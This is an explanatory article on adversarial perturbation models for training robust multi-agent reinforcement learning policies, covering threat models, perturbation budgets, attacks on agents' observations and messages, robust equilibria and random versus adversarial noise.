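# Adversarial perturbation models for training robust multi-agent reinforcement learning policies

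## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and training against perturbations

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent can control a warehouse robot, a traffic light or a single soldier in a video game. After each step, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agents to collect more reward over time.

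Standard training methods assume that agents observe their environment accurately. Outside a simulator, sensors drift, messages go missing and an attacker may tamper with either. A team with a near-perfect record can then lose every game it plays. One common remedy is to disturb the agents on purpose while they learn. A perturbation model specifies which signal to disturb, how to generate the disturbance and how large it may be.

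Suppose a team of three robots moves on a flat floor with three landmarks. The team does well when every landmark has a robot on it and no robots collide. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so each robot has to choose one based on the positions it sees. If robot 2 misreads a position, it can choose the landmark that robot 1 is heading for. Two robots then crowd one landmark and another stays empty, even though robots 1 and 3 have done nothing wrong. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a very similar example.

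The task is a standard benchmark. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) used it under the name cooperative navigation in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, and the current version is Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*. By default an episode lasts 25 steps, and at each step a robot stays put or moves left, right, down or up. The shared part of the reward is the negative sum of the distances from each of the three landmarks to its closest robot. A robot also loses one point for each collision. If the landmarks lie in a row one unit apart and every robot is in place, the shared part is 0. If robot 2 leaves the middle landmark for robot 1's, the shared part is −1 at every step until a robot corrects the mistake, and the two robots also lose points for their collisions.

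### States, observations, policies and returns

The usual formal description of such a task is a Markov game. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, write it as

$$G = (\mathcal{N}, S, \{A^i\}, \{r^i\}, p, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{N}$ is the set of $N$ agents. The state $s \in S$ is a complete description of the environment at one moment, consisting of the positions of all three robots and all three landmarks and the speeds of the robots. Agent $i$ picks an action $a^i$ from its set $A^i$, and the actions of all the agents together form the joint action $a$. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r^i(s, a)$, which is the same for every agent in a fully cooperative team. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later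 rewards count for less.

An agent usually receives an observation $o^i$ rather than the state itself. In Simple Spread, $o^i$ is a list of 18 numbers covering the robot's own velocity and position, the relative positions of landmarks and teammates, and a communication channel. An observation can be incomplete without being false, as when a robot sees only its nearest teammate. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) covers that case with the Dec-POMDP, a model in which a team shares one reward and each member acts on its own partial view. Observation perturbation instead makes the agent perceive something false. $\tilde{s}^i$ denotes the state as agent $i$ perceives it after the disturbance. Many papers call this "state perturbation", although the true state $s$ does not change.

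A policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability of each action given what agent $i$ perceives, and $\pi$ denotes the policies of the whole team. Many policies depend only on the latest observation. Amato warns that these can be arbitrarily worse than policies that also use earlier observations. Memory has an extra use under perturbation, because a robot can compare a suspicious reading with its memory of where its teammate stood a moment ago.

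The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the team follows $\pi$, and the action-value function $Q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the team takes the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. In many algorithms, one neural network, the actor, holds the policy, and a second, the critic, estimates one of these value functions. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic scores highly.

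### Training together, acting alone

If each robot learned on its own, the environment would seem to robot 1 to keep changing for no visible reason, because robots 2 and 3 are also learning and behave differently from one week of training to the next. Robot 1's stored experience would no longer match how the environment behaves. Lowe and colleagues observed that this difficulty eases when the learner knows what every robot did, because the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and the joint action, stay the same however much the policies change.

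That observation leads to centralized training with decentralized execution, the most common arrangement in MARL. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information that the agents will lack later, such as the true state or their teammates' actions. After training each agent acts on its own observations. Amato points out that nobody has defined the idea formally and takes it to include any such use of extra information. The policy gradient that Lowe and colleagues derived shows the division of labour:

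$$\nabla J(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)\; Q^i(x, a^1, \dots, a^N)\right].$$

$J(\theta_i)$ is agent $i$'s expected return as a function of its policy parameters $\theta_i$. The actor in the first factor depends only on $o^i$. The critic in the second factor takes all agents' actions and $x$, which can contain all the observations or additional state information. Only the actor is kept after training. This matters for robustness because the deployed robots have no component with access to the true state that could detect an error in robot 2's reading.

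Three algorithms recur in the research on perturbations. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), from the same 2017 paper, gives each agent its own centralized critic and an actor that outputs a continuous action. Amato reports that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though its centralized critic is now widespread. MAPPO, tested at length in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021), adapts PPO, a popular single-agent method that limits how far one update can move the policy, and adds a value function with access to global information during training. QMIX, described in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), has no separate actor. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines these estimates into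 a team value, under the constraint that raising one agent's value can never lower the team's. As a result, when each agent picks the action it estimates to be best, together they pick the joint action with the highest estimated team value.

The test environments are few as well. The multi-agent particle environments, which include cooperative navigation, are small two-dimensional worlds of moving discs and fixed landmarks. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, uses the strategy game StarCraft II but keeps only micromanagement, the control of individual units in a fight. Each unit has its own learning agent with a limited field of view, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. *SMACv2* (2022) describes a scenario called corridor, in which six units have to block a narrow passage to keep twenty-four attackers from surrounding them. The usual score is the share of games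 won. Clean performance, or performance without perturbations, is high. In 2021 tests by Yu and colleagues, one version of MAPPO reached a median win rate of at least 84% on every map.

### The worst allowed disturbance

Training against adversarial perturbations of observations began with single agents. Early methods, borrowed from image classification, attacked the agent during training, stored the perturbed experience and learned from it as usual. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed that in most environments this either destabilized training or did little against strong attacks. They argued that the field first needed to define the problem.

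Their definition is the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a Markov game with one agent. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary, a process that picks disturbances in order to lower the agent's return. When the true state is $s$, the agent perceives $\nu(s)$ and chooses its action accordingly, but the environment moves on from $s$. The adversary must keep $\nu(s)$ inside a set $B(s)$ of allowed states, since without a limit the problem becomes trivial. A common choice for this set is

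$$B(s) = \{\tilde{s} : \|\tilde{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

which lets the adversary shift every number the agent perceives by at most $\varepsilon$, the budget.

For a fixed policy, the worst adversary is easy to find in principle, because it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed. Finding the best policy for the agent is harder. An ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic policy that is optimal in every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when an adversary perturbs the agent's observations. Doing better in one state can then mean doing worse in another, and the agent may have to act at random to do well. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without disturbance earns nothing, because the adversary can always make the agent mistake one state for another, while an agent that acts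 at random still collects some reward. They proposed penalizing policies whose actions change sharply when the observation changes slightly.

Work on teams followed, with formal games in which every agent has its own adversary. Han and colleagues dealt with the trade-off between states by weighting each state by the probability that an episode starts there. With $\rho = (\rho^1, \dots, \rho^N)$ for the adversaries' policies, and $V_{\pi,\rho}$ for the value when the agents act on what those adversaries let them perceive, the objective becomes

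$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\rho} \sum_{s_0} \Pr(s_0)\, V_{\pi,\rho}(s_0).$$

The inner minimization holds the three robots' policies fixed and searches for the allowed disturbance that minimizes the team's return. That minimum return is the team's score, and the outer maximization searches for the policies with the highest score. Han and colleagues proved that such policies exist whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite.

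Adversarial training solves this problem approximately. The algorithm runs episodes with disturbed observations, adjusts the adversaries to lower the return, adjusts the policies to raise it, and repeats. Training with random noise has no inner minimization, so the policy learns to cope with typical disturbances, and the rare combination that sends two robots to one landmark has little effect on training. A trained adversary is a neural network that has found a damaging disturbance, but not provably the worst one, so a team's return against its training adversary is an optimistic estimate of its worst-case return.

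In 2022, Han and colleagues measured how perturbed observations affect reward in cooperative navigation, where rewards are negative and closer to zero is better. MADDPG averaged −389 with clean observations, −488 with random noise and −538 with a trained adversary. MAPPO started slightly higher, at −382, but fell further, to −524 and −572. The team that Han and colleagues trained with the max-min objective averaged −390 under noise and −401 under the adversary. The −401 result somewhat overstates the method's robustness, because the adversary came from the same training run and the team had practised against it. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the frozen policies, would be a harder test.

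### Why a team is harder to protect

Making each robot robust by itself and then putting the three together fails because the right action for one robot depends on what the others do. When robot 2 takes the wrong landmark, robot 1's plan, which was correct a second earlier, now leads to a collision. Robot 1's best response would be to give way and cover the empty landmark, but training without disturbance has given it little reason to learn that. He et al. point out that, in general, one agent's misleading information lowers the others' returns as well as its own.

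The robots can also receive different false readings at the same time. If robot 1's reading is shifted slightly left and robot 3's slightly right, both may settle on the middle landmark, even though neither shift alone would have changed anything. Han and colleagues note that single-agent methods assume one observation per step, so they cannot represent a team whose members have conflicting information about the state. With $N = 1$, there is no such conflict, and the multi-agent problem reduces to the single-agent one.

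Training is also harder because Robot 1 now learns among two changing teammates and up to three changing adversaries. A centralized critic helps somewhat, because an adversary that alters only observations doesn't change the transition probabilities. The expected return still changes, since it depends on what every agent will perceive and do next. Larger teams also have noisier learning signals even without adversaries. Lowe and colleagues analysed a toy game in which $N$ agents score only if all of them choose the same one of two actions. They found that the chance of a single-sample update pointing in a helpful direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$, so it is 128 times smaller with ten agents than with three.

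In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked a QMIX team in StarCraft by altering the observations of a single agent. They first trained a policy to find the actions by which that agent would hurt the team most, then searched for small changes to its observation that would induce those actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%. The observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the attack changed them by a total of 8.3 on average. Lin and colleagues could not use QMIX's own estimate of the team's value to find the most harmful action, because QMIX learns that estimate on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, and the estimate becomes unreliable once one agent stops doing so.

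Later tests found the same weakness elsewhere. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), attacks cut the win rates of both QMIX and MAPPO from 100% to below 15%, though MAPPO was somewhat more robust. The agents' own networks were identical under the two algorithms, so one hypothesis is that the difference came from training, and perhaps from the centralized mixer or critic. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in fully observable tasks, returns collapsed fastest where the task demanded the most cooperation. One of its attacks used only the agents' observations, yet in two StarCraft scenarios it did nearly as much harm as an attack with full access to the agents' networks. In a separate set of tasks, it became more effective as the agents' range of view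 increased.

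## Specifying the threat: what is perturbed, by whom and how far

Adversarial training prepares a team for the worst disturbance its threat model allows, so the threat model has to be chosen before training. It specifies which signal is perturbed and by how much, what the adversary knows and wants, how many agents it affects and when it acts. A team trained against one kind of disturbance may not withstand another, even if both can cause the same failure. For example, a drifting camera, a hacked radio link and a worn wheel can each send two robots to the same landmark, but training against one of these faults may not protect the team from the others.

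### The signal that goes wrong

A perturbation can affect a robot's observations, its actions, its reward or the dynamics of its environment. In an observation perturbation, robot 2's camera might place a landmark half a unit too far to the left, although the landmark itself has not moved. An action perturbation changes what the robot does without changing the reading, as when robot 2 chooses to go left but a jammed wheel keeps it in place. If the reward is wrong because the simulator misses some collisions, the team may learn to crash. A false reward does harm only during training, because the finished robots no longer use it. The dynamics can also differ from those in the simulator. On a slippery floor, for example, the same command carries a robot further than it did in training.

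After a wheel jams, robot 2 can still see where it is and try again. With a false reading, it sees no error to correct, and the mistake can last as long as the false readings do. He and colleagues note that earlier work on uncertain rewards and unpredictable teammates relied on agents seeing the true state. Those methods therefore don't solve the problem of false observations, although they are also called robust MARL.

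### Messages between agents

Many teams exchange messages, which an attacker can also alter. To the receiving agent, a message is part of its observation. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) splits each observation into the agent's own view of the environment and the messages from its teammates, and lets the attacker change only the messages. The attacker alters them only as a single victim receives them, so robot 2 can receive a false message while robots 1 and 3 receive the true one.

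An attacker can also control the sender. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied hostile agents that act normally but tamper with what they send, while their teammates don't know whom to distrust. If $m$ is the message such an agent would normally send and $\delta$ is the adversarial content, it sends either a blend or a sum:

$$\tilde{m} = (1-\omega)\,m + \omega\,\delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{m} = m + \delta,$$

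where $\omega$ sets the share of adversarial content. A neural network learns which $\delta$ lowers the team's return. In a predator-prey game with three predators, the first, nearly random messages did little harm. After training, the attacker cut the team's return by 40% in one version of the game and by 33% in a harder one. A different team, which steered cars through a junction, held up better: its success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%.

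The damage a false message does also depends on the kind of message. In 2026, Standen and colleagues attacked two kinds of team in a traffic game with up to 20 cars. In the first, cars shared their full observations, and altering messages at about half the steps lowered the team's reward from −28.2 to −218.4. In the second, cars had learned a vocabulary of four short messages, and the same attack left the reward almost unchanged, at −24.9 compared with −25.8 without an attack. The attacker's small budget may explain part of the difference. Each short message was a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), so the closest valid messages were 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by only 1, enough to blur it but not to turn it into another valid message.

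### How far: the budget and its norm

A budget means little without the norm that measures it. Take robot 2's 18-number observation in cooperative navigation and a budget of 0.5. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the adversary may shift all 18 numbers by 0.5 at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, the changes must satisfy

$$\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_{18}^2} \le 0.5.$$

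An adversary that spreads that budget evenly moves each number by only about 0.12, but it can also use the whole budget on one number. The $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore suits a camera whose readings may each be off by up to half a unit, and the $\ell_2$ budget suits an attacker who has to keep the total change small.

The budget also needs to make sense in the units of the task. Han and colleagues allowed a shift of 1.0 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm in their particle environments. If landmarks are one unit apart, that is enough to make a teammate on the left landmark appear to robot 2 to be on the middle one. A budget of 0.5 can move the teammate's apparent position only halfway between the two, which gives robot 2 some evidence that the observation is wrong.

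Han and colleagues define the allowed set separately for each agent and state, requiring only that it include the true state, so it doesn't have to be a ball around that state. If robot 1's sensor confuses $s_1$ with $s_2$ and robot 2's confuses $s_1$ with $s_3$, their allowed sets in $s_1$ are $\{s_1, s_2\}$ and $\{s_1, s_3\}$. This is a natural way to describe a known fault. Some budgets are penalties rather than strict limits. The message attacker that Xue and colleagues trained is penalized in proportion to the squared distance between the normal message and the one it sends, so it can still make a large change if the harm to the team outweighs the penalty. Withstanding such an attacker therefore doesn't clearly show how large a disturbance a policy can tolerate.

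### What the adversary knows and what it wants

In a white-box attack, the adversary has access to the agents' networks and can compute which small change to an input will most affect the output. Standen and colleagues assume this access because they want to find the worst case. Xue and colleagues consider that assumption too idealistic for many real situations and give their attacker no access to the networks. It sees only its own past observations and actions, the messages it receives and the message it was about to send. But it must still be trained on the team's rewards over many episodes, and an outsider with a radio transmitter may have no way to collect those rewards.

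The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as well. Xue and colleagues trained a filter that flags suspicious messages and tries to restore them, and at first it repaired most of the damage. When they froze the filter and retrained the attacker against it, the team's return fell again in the two predator-prey games, by about 30% and 20%. They then trained the filter against a growing collection of attackers, which raised its expected return in all six tasks they compared.

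Unlike a drifting sensor, an attacker has a goal, usually to lower the team's return. Many attacks are designed for a simpler goal, such as making the victim choose a different action. That action may be no worse, since a robot can often go around an obstacle on either side. Standen and colleagues therefore separate attack success, meaning that the victim's action changed, from attack impact, meaning that the team did worse. They compared an attack that pushed the victim away from its preferred action with one that gave more weight to actions the victim rated as bad. In a predator-prey game with diagonal moves and about half the steps under attack, the first attack lowered the reward from 35.6 to 30.6, and the second lowered it to 21.7. Without diagonal moves, the first attack did slightly more harm than the second.

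Both attacks rely on the victim's own estimates of which actions are good. In a small navigation game where those estimates were poor, Standen and colleagues tried eight attacks at the lowest attack rate. None reduced the reward below its normal 1.56, and five raised it to about 2. This is probably because the team had learned a mediocre strategy and the attacks pushed it towards a better one. A team can therefore look robust under a weak attack just because it had room to improve.

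### How many agents, and when

Attacks on a team can differ in how many agents they affect. The 2020 attack on a StarCraft team altered one agent's observations, whereas the formal games below give every agent an adversary. Xue and colleagues made two of four agents hostile in some StarCraft tasks but did not let the two coordinate, reasoning that coordination would make them easier to detect. For attacks on messages, the number of messages altered is a further limit. In a small traffic game, Standen and colleagues found that altering the most influential messages lowered the reward from −1.33 to −9.82, while altering randomly chosen messages lowered it to −7.52.

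An adversary can act at every step or only at the steps that matter most, and two attacks that act equally often can do very different amounts of damage. In the large traffic game, Standen and colleagues compared two timing rules from earlier research, which they also used to choose the victim. Both attacks picked messages at random, altered them in the same way and acted at about half the steps. One attacked when the victim saw a large gap between the values of its best and worst actions. It changed the victim's action in 96% of attacked steps and lowered the reward from −28.2 to −188.7. The other used the ratio between the highest and lowest action values. It changed the victim's action in every attacked step but left the reward at −29.4.

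### One adversary for each agent

He and colleagues build these choices into a formal game. They start from a Markov game with $N$ agents and add $N$ adversaries, one for each agent. Adversary $i$ sees the true state $s$ and chooses an action $b^i$ according to its policy $\rho^i$. A perturbation function $f$ then determines what agent $i$ perceives:

$$b^i \sim \rho^i(\cdot \mid s), \qquad \tilde{s}^i = f(s, b^i), \qquad a^i \sim \pi^i(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}^i).$$

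One example of a perturbation function is linear noise, $f(s, b^i) = s + b^i$. The budget keeps the perturbed state $\tilde{s}^i$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $s$. Agents may have different functions and budgets, so the game can describe a team in which robot 1 has a good camera and robot 2 has a poor one. Each adversary's reward is the negative of its agent's reward.

He and colleagues look for a robust equilibrium, a set of policies $(\pi_*, \rho_*)$ such that, for every agent $i$ and every state $s$,

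$$V^i_{\pi_*,\,(\rho^i,\,\rho^{-i}_*)}(s) \;\ge\; V^i_{\pi_*,\,\rho_*}(s) \;\ge\; V^i_{(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i}_*),\,\rho_*}(s).$$

The superscript $-i$ stands for everyone except $i$. The left inequality means that adversary $i$ cannot hurt its agent more by changing only its own policy $\rho^i$, and the right one means that agent $i$ cannot do better by changing only $\pi^i$. He et al. preferred this to a max-min objective because agents may have different interests, which leaves no single return to maximize.

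Their theorem says that a robust equilibrium exists, possibly one in which players act at random, under five assumptions:

- Rewards have an upper and a lower bound.
- The numbers of states, agent actions and adversary actions are finite.
- The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time.
- For each fixed $s$, the function $f(s,\cdot)$ is a bijection, which means that each adversary action produces a different report and each state has exactly one action that produces it as a report.
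- All agents share one reward function.

Robots on a continuous floor violate the second assumption, and the fifth excludes agents with differing interests, the case that motivated the equilibrium. A more serious difficulty appears with only one agent.

### When the best responses conflict

Imagine a robot that works forever in one of two rooms. In room A it earns 1 per step for going left, and in room B it earns 1 per step for going right. It never changes rooms, and an adversary can tell it that it is in either one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that knows its room earns

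$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

If the robot always goes left, it earns 100 in room A and 0 in room B. Always going right reverses these numbers, and tossing a coin earns 50 in each room. To guarantee 100 in room A, the robot must go left whatever report it receives, because the adversary could send any report there. But then it earns nothing in room B, so no policy is best in both rooms. Zhang and colleagues had already found this conflict for single agents.

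There is no robust equilibrium either. If the adversary sometimes gave the same report in both rooms, the robot would have to respond to it by going left to do as well as possible in room A, and by going right to do as well as possible in room B. It can't do both, so in an equilibrium the two rooms must produce different reports. The robot would then know which room it was in and earn 100 in either. But the adversary would then gain by sending the other room's report, so this isn't an equilibrium.

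Han and colleagues proved that teams, too, may have neither a policy that is optimal in every state nor a robust equilibrium. They show the first result with a two-agent game. In state $s_1$, the agents earn 1 and move to $s_2$ if they choose the same action. In $s_2$, they earn 1 and stay there if they choose different actions. Always choosing different actions is worth 0 from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$, while choosing by coin toss is worth 50 from both. Any policy that guarantees 100 from $s_2$ must produce different actions whatever the agents perceive, so it earns nothing from $s_1$.

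The second result is correct, but their published counterexample for it does not work. It changes the game so that agents who choose the same action in $s_1$ earn a reward of 1 and stay there. If both agents ignore what they perceive and choose actions by tossing coins, neither agent can change the chance of a match by itself, and neither adversary can change anything. These strategies therefore satisfy the definition of an equilibrium, with equality on both sides. The two-room example is a valid counterexample, and adding a second robot whose actions have no effect makes it a team game.

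The rooms also meet all five of He and colleagues' assumptions, so their existence theorem cannot hold as stated. It defines the optimal value by maximizing separately in each state. For the rooms, that gives 100 in A and 100 in B, but no single policy achieves both values. Solving each state separately works in an ordinary Markov game because an agent that sees the true state can use the solution for that state. Han and colleagues, a group that includes He and all five of He's co-authors, explain that separate solutions exist here as well, but an agent with a false report doesn't know which one to use.

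They solve this with the max-min objective, which weights the starting states. Suppose the robot starts in room A with probability 0.7. Always going left is then worth 70, tossing a coin 50 and always going right 30. Going left is therefore the robust choice, although a robot that starts in room B earns nothing. A best policy of this kind exists in every finite game because the weighted average is a single number that varies continuously with the policy, and the set of possible policies is closed and bounded. Changing the probability from 0.7 to 0.3 would reverse the robot's policy even if the adversary stayed the same, so the threat model should also include the starting probabilities.

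### A fixed adversary is just a bad sensor

The conflict between the rooms arises only if the adversary can respond to the robot's policy. If the adversary's policy is fixed, each true state produces each report with a fixed probability, just as a faulty sensor would. Han and colleagues prove that the game then becomes a Dec-POMDP, so existing methods for partial observability apply and the agents can learn what the reports usually mean.

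For example, an adversary that always names the wrong room is harmless once the robot learns to do the opposite of what the report suggests, which earns it 100 in both rooms. But the same robot earns 0 if the reports become truthful. Each fixed adversary defines a different Dec-POMDP, and the best policy for one can be the worst for another. Training with random noise from a fixed distribution is also training against a fixed adversary, because the noise doesn't change when the team's policy does.

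### A game with two players and two states

He et al. use a small game to show how much reward players give up in a robust equilibrium. Two players each choose action 0 or 1. In state $s_0$ they both earn 1 if their actions match, and in $s_1$ they both earn 1 if their actions differ. The state switches only after they earn a reward, and the discount factor is again 0.99.

With true observations, player 1 can always play 1 while player 2 plays 1 in $s_0$ and 0 in $s_1$. They earn a reward at every step, so the value is 100 from either state. Now suppose each player has an adversary that can report either the true state or the other one. If player 2's adversary reports $s_1$ in $s_0$, player 2 plays 0, the actions differ, and the players earn nothing. The state doesn't change, so the adversary can do this at every step and reduce the value from 100 to 0.

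At the robust equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin at every step and ignore the reports. Their actions match half the time, which gives them an even chance of a reward in either state:

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50.$$

The Q-learning method that He and colleagues designed for such games found this solution in about 7,000 training steps, with a value of 49.99.

Whether the coins are a good choice depends on how often the adversary acts. Suppose each report is false with probability $q$. Player 1 always plays 1 under the original policy, so only player 2's reports matter. The players then earn a reward with probability $1 - q$ at each step, for an expected return of $100(1-q)$. This beats the coins, which return 50 on average, whenever fewer than half the reports are false. With a sensor that errs one time in ten, the coins, though robust, would return 40 points less than the original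 policy's 90. When He and colleagues tested the policies under adversaries that lie more than half the time, they likewise found that the return from the coins stayed level while the return from the original policy kept falling.

### What memory adds

The coins are a robust equilibrium for players without memory, but players with a little memory can do far better. Suppose player 1 always plays 1 and player 2 alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1, regardless of what it perceives. If the game starts in $s_0$, the first actions match, which earns a reward and switches the state to $s_1$. The next actions differ, which earns a reward in $s_1$ and switches the state back to $s_0$. The players therefore earn 1 at every step, for a value of 100.

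If the game starts in $s_1$, the first actions match and earn nothing, so the state stays the same. At the second step the actions differ, and from then on the players earn a reward every time:

$$0 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{0.99}{1-0.99} = 99.$$

Disturbing the observations cannot affect these results, because neither player uses its observations. Players lose half the achievable return to the coins only because the equilibrium limits them to what they perceive at the current step.

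Player 2 needs very little memory for this. It can count steps, or remember its own last action and play the other one. He and colleagues extend their game to policies with memory, and these policies scored higher in all five of their larger test tasks. But this memory contains only the last $h$ reports, without a step counter or the player's own actions. If an adversary always reports $s_0$, then after the first few steps every report in memory is $s_0$, and player 2 can no longer tell an even step from an odd one.

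From then on, the players' actions match with some constant probability $m$. They need on average $1/m$ steps to earn a reward in $s_0$ and $1/(1-m)$ steps to earn one in $s_1$. Over a long game, their average reward per step is

$$\frac{2}{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{1-m}} = 2m(1-m),$$

which is never more than one half. Their long-run average is thus no better than with coins, however many reports they remember.

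The same adversary is a counterexample to a remark by He and colleagues. They write that, because $f(s,\cdot)$ is a bijection, an adversary with a deterministic policy permutes the states, meaning that no two states receive the same report. Let $b = 0$ mean "report the true state" and $b = 1$ mean "report the other one". In each state, the two actions produce different reports, as the bijection assumption requires. Yet an adversary that plays 0 in $s_0$ and 1 in $s_1$ has a deterministic policy and reports $s_0$ both times. The assumption applies only to the adversary's choices within one state, so it allows two states to receive the same report.

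The difference affects how much harm an adversary can do. Han and colleagues show that if a fixed adversary permutes the states, the result is an ordinary Markov game with new names for the states. No information is lost, so players who learn the names can earn 100 again. If every report is $s_0$, the reports contain no information about the state, and players can get that information only from something the adversary cannot alter, such as player 2's step counter. A counter would be of little use in cooperative navigation because the landmarks are in new places each episode, so a robot would have to rely on readings from before the attack or on a second sensor.

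Even the alternating players are safe only under this threat model. If the adversary can change actions instead of observations, and it flips player 2's action at every other step, starting with the first, then player 2 always plays 0 while player 1 always plays 1. Starting from $s_0$, where their actions have to match, they never earn a reward.

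## Adding noise to observations: random, linear and Gaussian formats

The simplest way to prepare a team for false readings is to add random numbers to its observations during training. This needs no adversary and almost no extra computation, and it resembles many real faults, such as errors from a worn camera, which are unrelated to the team's weak points. But random errors rarely combine in the ways that do the most damage. The linear and Gaussian formats, which He and colleagues tested in 2023, therefore let a learned adversary choose the direction of the noise.

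### Noise without an aim

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studies a task much like a small warehouse. Four robots share an 8×8 grid with obstacles, and each has 64 steps to reach its own goal. A robot sees only the 5×5 window around itself, in three layers: one marks obstacles, one marks other robots, and one marks a single cell in the direction of the goal. Its observation is therefore a list of 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 numbers, each 0 or 1. Four kinds of random noise are common for such inputs, and each fits a different fault:

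- **Gaussian noise** adds a sample from a bell curve centred on zero to every number. It fits a sensor whose error is the sum of many small, independent causes. Most errors are small, but there is no upper limit.
- **Uniform noise** adds a number between −ε and ε, with every value equally likely. It fits rounding errors, or a sensor with a guaranteed tolerance.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise** picks a few entries at random and sets them to the lowest or highest possible value. It fits dead pixels and false detections. On the grid, a robot sees a wall that doesn't exist or misses one that does.
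- **Channel dropout** blanks a whole layer. It fits a failed sensor or a lost data feed. A robot without its second layer sees no other robots at all.

The designer also has to decide how long an error lasts. Most implementations draw new noise at every step, and a robot with memory can average much of it away. For example, the mean of four readings with independent errors has half the typical error of one reading. Averaging doesn't help with a badly calibrated camera, which has the same error all day. To prepare a team for that fault, the designer can draw one error at the start of an episode and keep it until the end.

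Designers must also decide how often to disturb the agents. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) trains small drones to keep a safe distance from each other when their position data are unreliable. The drones first learn with accurate observations. In the second phase, each training iteration corrupts observations at a randomly drawn rate, so the policy trains on both nearly clean and heavily corrupted episodes. The reward still depends on the drones' true positions. Only the timing of the corruption is random, because a gradient attack produces the false observations.

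Noise can also be added in training, in testing or in both. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried all three, adding uniform noise scaled by 0.2 to the agents' estimates of which cards were in play. With noise in both phases, the paper's method for steering a team towards an additional outcome still generally beat the standard algorithm. This is the easiest of the three cases for a learner, because it has already trained with the noise it faces in testing.

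### What random noise misses

Suppose a robot multiplies each of its 75 inputs by the same weight $w$, adds up the results and turns left if the total exceeds a threshold. A neural network is more complicated, but it responds to small enough changes in roughly this way. Now let noise move every input up or down by ε at random. Most of the changes cancel, and the total shifts by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

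$$w\varepsilon\sqrt{75} \approx 8.7\,w\varepsilon.$$

An adversary with the same budget moves all 75 inputs in the same direction and shifts the total by $75\,w\varepsilon$. Random signs would all match the adversary's about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ draws, so a team could train with this noise for years without encountering the worst case.

The difference between random and adversarial noise matters most when a decision has some margin. If the robot's total is $20\,w\varepsilon$ below the threshold, random noise pushes it over in about 1% of steps. Four robots make at most 256 decisions in 64 steps, so random noise would change two or three of them, and the robots could often recover at the next step. An adversary could change all 256 with 27% of its budget. The ratio of the adversary's shift to the typical random shift is the square root of the number of inputs, so the adversary's advantage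 is smaller for small observations. With the 18 inputs of cooperative navigation, the adversary shifts the total by 18 units and random noise typically shifts it by 4.2.

This calculation assumes that each input can rise or fall, but Ahmed clips disturbed inputs to the range from 0 to 1, so the input for an empty cell can only rise and the input for an occupied cell can only fall. The noise on each input is therefore no longer centred on zero. If 10 of the 75 inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, clipped random signs raise the robot's total by $27.5\,w\varepsilon$ on average, enough to cross the threshold most of the time. An adversary can still raise it by $65\,w\varepsilon$. In a real network, positive and negative weights would cancel part of this drift. A policy can also learn to allow for the drift if it trains with the same clipped noise, but not if the noise is introduced only in testing.

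The difference in effect between random and adversarial noise is sometimes modest. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) added noise to the positions and communication rates that a central controller received from a group of mobile agents. It compared uniform noise with noise from trained adversaries at budgets of 0.025 and 0.05, testing each of five models 100 times. The adversarial noise generally had the stronger effect. A policy trained to act smoothly within a budget of 0.05 did slightly better than the ordinary policy under noise and slightly worse without it.

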